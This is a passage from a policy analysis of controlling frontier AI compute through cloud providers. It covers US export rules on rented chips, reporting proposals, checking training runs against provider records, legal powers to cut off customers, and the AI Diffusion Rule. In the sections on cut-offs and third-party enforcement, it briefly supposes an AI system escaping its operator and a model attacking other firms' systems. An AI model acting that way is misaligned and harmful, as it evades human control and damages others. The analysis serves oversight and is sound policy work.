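The rule's origin may complicate requests for guidance, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have to interpret and enforce a text that other parts of the government drafted. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to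 AI chips in overseas data centres*.

### Controlling chips or controlling access

BIS had asked for advice on rented compute three years earlier. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, replied that the government should take advantage of the fact that rented compute is easier to control than a chip that someone has sold. Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation known as GovAI. Their comparison, in outline:

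| What a government may want to control | Chips that a company sells abroad | Compute that a company rents out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Provider can restrict access by country |
| User | Checked only at the time of sale | Provider can keep checking |
| Use | Unknown after the sale | Provider can see how much compute the customer uses |
| Later changes | Seller cannot stop the use | Provider can reduce or end access |

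A buyer can also build a cluster from chips collected through many small purchases, whereas a tenant has only the compute it is currently renting.

Heim and Egan recommended controlling access customer by customer. American providers would check anyone who used enough compute to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They would refuse that much compute to companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special licences. Chinese companies not on the list could continue to rent. Providers would also report every six months how much compute they supplied to each region, so the government could notice if Chinese companies were splitting large jobs or renting abroad to free up chips at home.

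The paper opposed, for now, a ban on renting compute to whole countries. It argued that a ban would take business from American providers, push China to develop its own chips and send customers to countries with less regulation. While a Chinese developer rents from an American company, the US government can find out how much compute the developer uses and cut off its access at a dangerous moment. If the developer moves to a Chinese data centre, the government can do neither.

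The 2026 rule is much stricter. It covers companies because of where they or their parent companies are based, whether or not they are on a list, and it can apply to a customer with about 760 H100s. That customer would need a decade to reach the threshold that Heim and Egan supported.

One part of their case has weakened since 2023. They argued that existing models had not shown national security risks serious enough to justify broad restrictions, and that the United States would discover such risks first because it led in frontier models. They said the government could extend the restrictions once the risks became significant. By late 2026, models that anyone could download were building working attacks on web browsers, so a government could reasonably conclude that the risks had become significant.

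The rule also reaches providers that Heim and Egan's plan could not easily have covered. The US government can order Amazon to check its customers, but it has less direct power over a Malaysian company with no American owners. That company still needs Nvidia's chips, so BIS can make customer checks a condition of getting them. This also partly addresses the concern about customers moving elsewhere, since a provider in any country needs the same chips to offer the same service.

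Customer-by-customer control remains better at separating dangerous uses from ordinary ones. BIS could combine the two approaches through its case-by-case licences. For example, it could allow a Chinese carmaker to rent 2,000 chips in Japan on condition that the provider reports the carmaker's usage each month and can cut it off within an hour. It is uncertain whether BIS will do this, and reviewing each customer would require staff who understand what they can learn from the provider's records.

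### The bills in Congress

The rule applies when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Virginia data centre appears to fall outside the rule, because the chips never leave the United States. Wiley concludes in its alert that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not completely overturn it.

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud. BIS could then treat the rental of chips as the controlled activity, wherever the chips were. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that implementing the act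 would require customer checks like those in banking.

The act also needs the approval of the Senate and the President's signature. Its Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The act would give BIS a power without specifying how to use it, so its effect would depend largely on the regulations that followed. A threshold of 760 chips inside the United States would affect American hyperscalers far more than the November rule does.

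Congress may also tighten chip controls through the annual defence bill, which it passes almost every year and which often carries other measures.

### Effects on Chinese developers

The rule has been in force for less than a month, and existing services can continue until February, so any effect on Chinese developers' new models has had little time to appear. These developers can also still rent smaller groups of chips abroad without a licence, and their providers can apply for licences to supply larger groups.

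Much will depend on what Chinese companies can use instead. They could rent in the United States while that remains legal, or use more Chinese-made chips, and they may also be able to buy some American ones. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy on exporting certain chips to China, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that selling Nvidia's H200 to China will help Chinese companies build better frontier models, and that the licence conditions are hard to enforce.

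An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets Chinese companies buy H200s but refuses licences to rent those companies the same chips in Japan, it will move compute from data centres where a provider can cut off the customer to ones where nobody outside China can.

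## Reporting, verification and cutting off access

Export controls withhold compute from customers because of where their parent companies are based, whereas a safety rule would have to withhold it because of something a customer did, such as training a very large model without telling the government. Enforcing such a rule requires first finding out what the customer did and checking the evidence. Compute providers could help by reporting how much compute exists, by supplying records that confirm or contradict a developer's account, and, as a last resort, by cutting off a customer's access.

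### The US reporting proposal of September 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American companies report every quarter if they were training, or planned to train within six months, a "dual-use foundation model" using more than 10^26 operations, or if they owned or were acquiring a large computing cluster. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that could threaten national security, for instance by making it easier to build weapons.

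A cluster counted as large if its theoretical peak was above 10^20 operations a second and its machines were connected by network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. SB 1047 used the same peak threshold, which takes about 100,000 H100s to reach at 16-bit precision. The network requirement excluded ordinary servers that happen to be in the same building, but not typical training clusters, in which each H100 has its own 400-gigabit link.

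At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the limit would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The two duties therefore covered computing on a similar scale, but would often have fallen on different companies. If a developer rented its machines, the developer would have reported the model and the provider would have reported the cluster, probably earlier, because the cluster has to exist before training can start. BIS would then have sent each company questions on topics such as safety tests and the protection of model weights, and given it 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

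The draft reporting rule would not have required a provider to report what each tenant trained on its cluster. The Commerce Department's separate draft on customer checks covered tenants' training, but only for foreign customers. If an American developer rented machines and did not disclose a training run, neither draft would have required the provider to report it. Heim and colleagues had recommended that providers also record and validate American customers' use of compute above frontier thresholds.

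BIS based its proposal on President Biden's AI order, which invoked a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and the proposal never took effect.

### Disclosing capacity

According to the Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a submission to the European Commission on a planned law of that name, a Commission workshop in June 2025 revealed that nobody knew how much cloud capacity Europe had. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants providers to publish their capacity in gigawatts, the number and type of their processors, and monthly averages of how much space customers use and how much they reserve. It argues that without these figures, governments could spend public money on data centres that Europe doesn't need.

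These figures would also help AI regulators. A count of chips sets an upper limit on the training possible in a country. At 40% utilisation, for example, 20,000 H100s would need nearly five months to perform 10^26 operations. A sudden rise in reserved capacity could be an early sign of a large project. But regulators can't tell from monthly averages across all customers which customer is responsible, so the averages are useful for planning but of little use for enforcement. Figures for a single site could expose a large customer's plans to competitors, so a regulator could collect those in confidence and publish national totals.

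Some American proposals would produce similar information for environmental reasons. A bill by Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A July plan from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would have data-centre developers and operators disclose their energy and water needs to the communities where they want to build.

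Fifty megawatts can power about 36,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and those chips could perform 10^26 operations in 81 days. The bill would therefore cover most sites that could train a frontier model, but a developer could finish a training run long before the annual report was due.

### Comparing a provider's records with a developer's declaration

Suppose a law requires developers to declare the size of every large training run, and places heavier duties on models that took more than 10^25 operations. Tern, the invented start-up that rents 5,000 H100s through a reseller, declares that it trained one model over four months with 8 × 10^24 operations. A regulator could check the declaration as follows:

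1. It identifies the customer. The reseller's file contains Tern's legal name and tax number, and the coded number under which the hyperscaler bills Tern's machines.
2. It collects the machine time. The hyperscaler's bills show 5,000 H100s for 122 days, or about 14.6 million chip-hours.
3. It calculates the ceiling. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The declared run accounts for only 15% of that.
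4. It asks Tern about the rest. Tern replies that testing and preparing data took 5 million chip-hours. That leaves 9.6 million for training, and raises the implied utilisation to 23%.
5. It compares this answer with the telemetry. The hyperscaler's readings show the pattern of training on all 5,000 chips for 80 days, which comes to 9.6 million chip-hours. Tern's division of the time is therefore plausible. But counters on the chips indicate that they ran at about 40% of their peak speed during training.
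6. It recalculates. At 40% utilisation, 9.6 million chip-hours amount to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly 70% more than Tern declared and above the legal threshold.

The gap is much larger than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in such estimates, but it doesn't prove that Tern lied. The records show how much training took place on the machines, but not how many models it produced. Tern might have trained two models with 7 × 10^24 operations each, or abandoned a first attempt and started again.

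To decide between these explanations, the regulator would need evidence from Tern, such as training logs and dated checkpoints. The regulator could calculate the number of parameters from the size of the weights file. For example, a 200-gigabyte file with two bytes per parameter holds 100 billion parameters. Training a dense model of that size with 8 × 10^24 operations would use about 13 trillion tokens, and Tern's logs should show that number.

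Even if the records had agreed, Tern could have hidden a second run on another provider's machines. A developer that knew its provider's figures could also adjust its declaration to match, so the regulator should collect both sets of records before either company sees the other's. The regulator should also compare the records itself, because a provider would need Tern's logs to do so, and those logs could be valuable to the provider's own AI lab.

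### Who decides to cut off a customer

Providers already cut off customers under their own terms, as Microsoft did with Israel's defence ministry. The customer can complain or sue, but no public authority has to approve the decision first. The Open Markets Institute wants European law to stop providers from arbitrarily restricting, degrading or ending access, and cites the International Criminal Court prosecutor's lost Microsoft account as an example of the danger. A law that used providers to enforce AI rules would therefore have to require some cut-offs and forbid others.

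American proposals differ on who should make the decision. The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). In a statement that also promised due process, one of its sponsors called this "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

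Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let the government block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to order the block. A judge is less likely than a politician to act for political reasons, but may take days over a decision that an official could make in an hour. Neely also objects to letting a company write the first draft of a test that it would legally have to meet.

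These powers are aimed at models, but BIS already has a possible precedent in export law for ordering that compute be withdrawn from a company. If BIS believes that a violation is imminent, it can issue a *temporary denial order*, which forbids others to supply controlled goods to a named company. It doesn't have to hear the company first. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. The company can appeal, and an administrative law judge reviews the case. An order covering compute would need a shorter time limit, because Tern's whole contract lasts 180 days.

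The more a measure would harm a customer, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A flag from a workload classifier is weak evidence, since most flags may be wrong when few customers cheat. It could justify questioning the customer but not cutting off its access. A gap in the customer's records could justify demanding its logs within, say, ten days. If the customer refused, or the logs confirmed an undeclared training run, the regulator could order the provider to suspend the machines after giving the customer written reasons and a chance to reply. In an emergency, such as a model attacking other companies' systems, the regulator could suspend the machines at once and hold a hearing within a few days. In either case the provider should preserve the checkpoint so that the customer could resume if it won an appeal.

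The law also has to settle who pays for a mistake. Tern pays $240,000 a day for its machines and may lose much more if it misses a deadline. If the provider carelessly reported the wrong number of chip-hours, it would be reasonable to hold the provider liable. If the provider obeyed a mistaken order, the government should compensate Tern, and Tern shouldn't be able to sue the provider for breaking the contract. American banks have similar protection when they report suspicious customers. Without such protection, a provider would have reason to delay while its lawyers studied each order.

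Penalties need to be large enough to deter providers from ignoring their duties. SB 1047 would have fined the operator of a computing cluster up to $50,000 for a first violation. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 H100s brings in that much revenue in 15 minutes.

### What the bills in Congress require of providers

Hashim and colleagues compare three major bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what they require of developers:

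| Bill | Main requirement for developers | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Meeting safety standards that the government sets | Government evaluators inside the companies |

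None of the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe falls specifically on compute providers. An earlier version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, defines three sizes of developer but does not define a compute provider, a data centre or a computing cluster. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress did define a "covered data center". At the state level, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the laws in California and New York place obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors.

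Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, so some of the developers' duties could apply to them in that role. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out computers, would not have those duties merely because OpenAI trained a model on its machines.

Providers' records could still matter under these bills. The July FRONTIER Act counted a company as a "large" developer if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds were $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would count as very large. Compute is one of the main costs of developing AI, so a provider's invoices would be good evidence of whether a company had spent $1 billion.

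Under the July text, a developer counts as "large" only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $2 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would therefore escape heavier duties such as annual audits. The revenue tests in California and New York have the same gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the laboratory would still have the bill's basic transparency and incident-reporting duties, which start at the compute threshold regardless of revenue.

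An order to halt a model would be of little use if it bound only the developer and the developer refused to obey or had lost control of the model. The government would then need the cloud provider to suspend the machines running it, but a provider without a clear legal duty to do so might hesitate to break its contract with the developer. Addressing the order to both companies could avoid this problem.

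### Limiting compute by degrees

A regulator could also limit a customer's compute without ending its access. In the December 2026 policy paper that Smith presented, Microsoft proposes that legislation authorise graduated measures in advance. The measures would begin with requests for more information, then add testing, safeguards, monitoring and conditions on a model's use. Restrictions on computing power would come near the end, along with stronger public control.

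Refusing a customer *more* compute is the mildest of these restrictions. After three months, Tern asked for 20,000 chips, with which it would have passed 10^26 operations in another four months. If the regulator kept Tern at 5,000 chips, it would need another 16 months instead. Tern could continue all its existing work, and the regulator would gain a year to examine the model.

Governments could apply the same idea to the whole industry. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute would be the easiest input to limit because providers already meter it, whereas a regulator would have far less to measure if it limited research staff or algorithms.

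However, a limit on compute only loosely limits capabilities. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halved the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. If a rule let each developer's training compute double every year, effective compute would therefore grow more than fivefold a year. The regulator would have to tighten the limit as algorithms improved, and test models to know by how much. It would also have to count experiments, which use more of a developer's compute than final training runs do.

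Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the computing capacity that companies add each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, they will be adding four times as much by then.

A much blunter proposal is to stop building data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt new construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. This would be easy to enforce, since building sites of that size are hard to hide. But companies could still use existing data centres and replace the chips inside them. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and draws about 1.4 times as much power, so the same electricity supply could support roughly 60% more computing. Much of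 the harm would also fall on other users, because the five leading developers use at most about two-fifths of the world's AI compute.

### Kraakman's test for enforcement by third parties

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should make third parties enforce its rules. He was writing about people such as accountants and lawyers, who can prevent a fraud by refusing to approve a transaction. (The EU's Digital Markets Act uses "gatekeeper" in a different sense.) He gave four conditions:

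- The misconduct is serious, and practical penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
- The third party has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The third party can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- The law can induce the third party to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Large training runs meet the first two conditions fairly well. A fine may not deter a developer that expects to earn billions from being first, and it cannot deter an AI system that has escaped its operator. A provider has commercial reasons to cut off customers who don't pay or who attack its network, but it loses money by turning away a developer for missing a government deadline.

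Whether a provider meets the other two depends on the rule:

| Breach | Can the provider detect it? | Can it prevent it? | Can the customer go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training run above 10^26 operations | Usually, with the regulator's help | Yes | With difficulty |
| Training that continues after a stop order | Yes, on its own machines | Yes | With difficulty |
| Release of a model without a required safety test | No | Only if a regulator alerts it and it hosts the model | Easily, if the model is small |
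| Cyberattack with a small open model | Rarely | Only after someone complains | Easily |

The cloud market is concentrated enough to make it hard for the largest customers to go elsewhere. Ramzanali reports that the three biggest providers have two-thirds of the market and about 60% of the world's AI data centres. Airlines and banks already check customers for the government, and the three largest American passenger airlines have 63% of their market, while the three largest commercial banks have only 35%.

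Market share matters less if one careless provider has enough machines for the job. A neocloud could probably supply Tern's 5,000 chips, so a duty on only the three largest providers would work for frontier developers but do little about companies like Tern.

Kraakman also distinguished between "bouncers", who keep wrongdoers out, and "chaperones", who watch over a continuing relationship. A provider that checks customers at sign-up acts as a bouncer. Most of what matters about a training run happens after the customer gets access to the machines, so the provider would also have to act as a chaperone, which costs more and intrudes more on the customer.

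### Developers that own their machines

Kraakman's test assumes that the third party is independent of the wrongdoer. But Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI mostly use machines that belong to their own corporate groups. By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, these three used 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by the five leading developers. So for roughly half of frontier computing, the company that would have to cut off the developer is its parent.

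A reporting duty can still apply to companies that train AI on their own clusters. The 2024 BIS proposal covered anyone who owned a large enough cluster, whether or not they rented it out. But a regulator would have less reason to trust a comparison of two sets of records from the same company, so it would need outside evidence, such as chip makers' sales records, the utility's meter readings or its own inspections. It would also have to order the company itself to stop, and back the order with fines, a court or the power to disconnect the site.

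The problem is less obvious when a provider rents machines to a developer it has invested in. Ramzanali writes that the parent companies of the big clouds supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the same firms. Google could lose money on its stake in Anthropic if it reported the company, and could help Gemini compete if it cut Anthropic off. This is another reason for a regulator to make the decision and for the provider only to supply records and carry out orders. Ramzanali goes further and recommends structural separation, which would restrict cloud companies' ownership of businesses that conflict with their role as suppliers.

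### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also avoid notice by dividing one training run among several data centres. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each have the same total computing speed as one cluster at the limit in the BIS proposal, but each site alone has only a tenth of that speed. The network links between the sites would have determined whether they counted as one cluster.

In ordinary training, the machines exchange results after every step. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each exchange moves 2 terabytes, which takes 53 seconds at 300 gigabits a second. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites would spend most of their time waiting. A developer would therefore want much faster links, and under the BIS definition, the sites would then have counted as one cluster.

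Newer methods need far less communication. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed that with a method called DiLoCo, groups of machines could train separately for about 500 steps before exchanging results. At ten seconds a step, the sites in this example would exchange 2 terabytes every 83 minutes, which requires a link of about 3 gigabits a second. That is a hundredth of the speed in the BIS definition, so the sites would have counted as ten separate clusters, none of them large enough to report. The 2023 experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and training this way can be less efficient.

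A rule can deal with much of this by counting compute per customer instead of per cluster. If the sites belong to different providers, the regulator would add up the figures. That wouldn't work for sites in countries that don't share their records.

### Models too small to notice

Adding up each customer's compute doesn't help if the total is small. A training run of 10^24 operations takes 500 H100s about eight weeks and costs around $1.4 million. Many ordinary businesses spend that much on cloud services. The run is also only a tenth of the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. A provider could probably tell that the customer was training a model, but would have no reason to ask about it.

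If small models become dangerous, the obvious response is to lower the compute threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). This limit would protect small developers from a regulator that wanted to expand its powers. But if someone found a way to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the regulator could not cover it until Congress changed the law.

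## Rules written without providers' input

A compute provider could have spotted some of the flaws in the rules and bills described so far. SB 1047 defined a large cluster by its speed without giving a number precision, for example, and the Commerce Department's draft on customer checks covered services on which nobody can train a model. Companies cite mistakes like these when they ask governments to consult them earlier. Their argument has four steps:

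1. Rules about compute depend on facts about infrastructure, such as how many chips an ordinary data centre holds.
2. Providers know many of these facts, and few others do.
3. Officials who don't ask providers therefore get the facts wrong.
4. Rules based on wrong facts fail or do harm.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong. Negotiated prices, real utilisation and the number of accelerators in a cloud region are all private. The other two steps are harder to establish, because officials can learn facts in other ways and rules can fail for other reasons. The best test is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 without first holding a formal comment period, and never enforced.

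### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It then exempted or limited shipments according to where the buyer and its parent company were based, in three tiers:

- Companies in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and Britain, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
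- China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes remained under the existing strict controls.
- Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, had a quota.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). At about 15,800 TPP per H100, they work out as follows:

| Route for buyers in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
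| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the country's government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

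A *validated end user* is a company that BIS has approved in advance after reviewing its security. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which covered their data centres everywhere except the embargoed countries. Companies with this status could place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25% in all middle-tier countries combined. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

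An American provider with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, while one with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) has "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in its headline, which suggests that the rule served the largest cloud companies, but Microsoft also opposed the quotas.

The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it placed no new limits on using a model over the internet. Buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside those countries enough compute to train such a model. A German data centre would have needed BIS's permission to rent that much compute to a Polish developer.

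### How BIS prepared it

BIS published the rule five days before President Biden left office. Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, both to comment and to prepare to comply. American export law allowed BIS to skip the usual draft, and skipping it meant BIS did not have to analyse the rule's effect on small businesses.

The rule's introduction describes a year of work with the defence, energy and state departments and the intelligence agencies, but does not mention any talks with cloud companies. The White House (2025) said the rule followed ten months of engagement with industry, members of Congress and allied governments. A week earlier, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, had written in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that there was no consultation at all.

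Providers probably had limited input into BIS's export rule. Glueck had already criticised a draft in December, in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), which listed the 20 countries the draft favoured. The final list dropped Poland and Switzerland but was otherwise the same. In early January Glueck expected companies to have only 60 days to prepare, but BIS eventually gave them twice that. Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025) quoted Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, as saying he understood that BIS had lengthened the comment period because of industry's concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule.

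Large companies therefore had some influence on the rule before its release. But they had no formal chance to correct the text, and a small provider without lobbyists in Washington probably had no chance at all. A public comment period would also have left a record of the facts companies gave BIS and how BIS responded.

### Objections about fact

Glueck's main factual objection was that ordinary cloud services need far more chips than the rule allowed without a licence. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were for fewer than 1,700 GPUs. Both could be true if most orders come from universities and small companies but most chips go to cloud providers. A site with 1,700 H100s draws only about 2.4 megawatts, which is small for a data centre. BIS would have needed to know how many chips providers keep in each region to settle the question, and Glueck didn't give that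 number either.

Glueck also described the small-order limit as a quota for a whole country. The published rule applied it to each buyer separately, so either the draft was stricter or he misread it. Under the published rule, small orders qualified only if the exporter shipped directly to the chips' owner, a problem Glueck didn't mention. A university in Poland that bought one server from a local dealer would have needed a licence. Server makers could have told BIS how many customers buy through local dealers.

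Some of Glueck's questions had answers in the final text. He asked about data centres where one company owns the machines and another manages them. For validated end users, the rule required the chips' owner to apply and name the other companies involved, and required a separate operator to get its own authorisation. He also asked whether replacing old machines would use up a country's quota. Under the rule, chips stopped counting towards the quota once they failed or their owner resold them.

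Newer chips would have used up the quota faster. The White House described the basic country quota as 50,000 "advanced GPUs", which is right for the H100, but it would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s. BIS probably intended this, since it wanted to limit computing power rather than the number of chips.

The objection about existing commitments was stronger. BIS counted only exports after the rule's effective date towards the country quotas, and it gave shipments in transit by 15 May another month to arrive. But a provider that had promised a Malaysian customer 60,000 chips for 2026 would still have needed validated status to deliver them. BIS couldn't have known how many such commitments existed without asking providers, because the contracts are confidential.

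Providers disagreed about the security requirements. The draft that Glueck read tied universal status to FedRAMP High, an American standard for clouds that hold sensitive government data, which requires yearly outside audits and restrictions on staff. He said thousands of commercial data centres don't meet the standard and have no reason to. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft asked the government to drop the quotas and the second-class status of allies but keep the security standards. If BIS had consulted both companies, it would still have needed an independent estimate of the standards' cost.

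The rule contains other signs that BIS knew too little about daily operations. A company with universal status had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data centre. In the meantime it could show exporters its authorisation letter, but the rule's explanation didn't make clear whether shipments could start before the 180 days were over. BIS also estimated that this worldwide licensing system would add only 800 submissions. These would take between 400 and 1,200 hours in total, based on BIS's figures of about half an hour for a licence application and an hour and a half for an exception. The estimate covers filling in forms but not the security work needed to qualify.

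Nvidia's factual objection was weaker. Its statement (Nvidia) said the rule would control technology found in gaming PCs. The rule did cover the fastest gaming chips, but an exception let companies export chips to most countries without a licence if they were not designed or marketed for data centres.

### Objections about lost sales

Glueck also predicted that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and hand it to China. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that all countries other than the United States and China, including the 18 allies, have received less than a fifth of the world's AI compute since 2022. American companies could have lost much of their future growth abroad under the rule, but not four-fifths of the market.

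Trade bodies made broader predictions. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned of "unintended and lasting damage" to the economy (The Washington Times, 2025). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation expected that countries forced to choose between American and Chinese technology might choose China (The National, 2025). Their choice would depend on how good and how plentiful Chinese chips become, which American cloud companies have no special knowledge of.

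In April 2025, Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, dismissed the worry about revenue, saying that demand for AI chips was so high that Nvidia had "done just fine" (Combs (2025), in *'Nvidia has done just fine'*). His reply is somewhat convincing for earlier export controls but not very convincing for the Diffusion Rule, because companies did not yet have to comply with it.

A government can reasonably accept lost sales in exchange for security, and companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate those losses. But a mistake about how people buy servers adds costs without making anyone safer. The rule's main mistakes of this kind were its treatment of dealers, its unclear notice period and its failure to account for existing contracts. The government could have corrected all of them without abandoning the tiers or the quotas.

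### Allied governments and the case for the rule

Allied governments objected mainly to the tiers. The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 member states in the middle tier, and members of the European Parliament (2025) said this threatened the single market. Two European commissioners called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", in their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that European officials and researchers also feared the limits could derail plans to train models on the EU's public supercomputers. BIS could have learned all this from governments without asking a cloud company.

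Outside experts were divided. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping country tiers, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland and stronger action against smuggling. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the exemption for published weights would push middle-tier countries towards open models, and described China as the most prolific contributor of such models. AI companies were also divided. Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, supported the framework as a way to extend America's lead.

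The drafters had serious reasons for the rule. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, and a worldwide licence requirement would have let BIS see where large shipments went. BIS set the limits for national validated end users about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Middle-tier countries could have built large AI services, but their biggest clusters would have stayed roughly a generation behind the frontier. An official also told reporters that the rule would speed up small orders, which had faced long licensing delays (Breaking Defense).

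### Two days before the deadline

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The announcement did not mention order sizes, dealers or contracts, or identify any specific factual error in the rule.

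For a time the government negotiated large exports country by country. According to Tom's Hardware, licences for Nvidia and Cerebras to supply the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own.

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule. BIS therefore had to submit the decision to Congress before it could formally take effect (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

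BIS finally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented compute. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept two parts, an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips and a provision that extends American export law to many foreign-made chips wherever they are going. BIS again invited comments only after the new rule had taken effect.

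### "Bona fide operators"

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply companies with Chinese parents. The Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations. After BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied.

On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS answered that it did. By then some companies might have broken the law without realising it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*. The guidance pointed them to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

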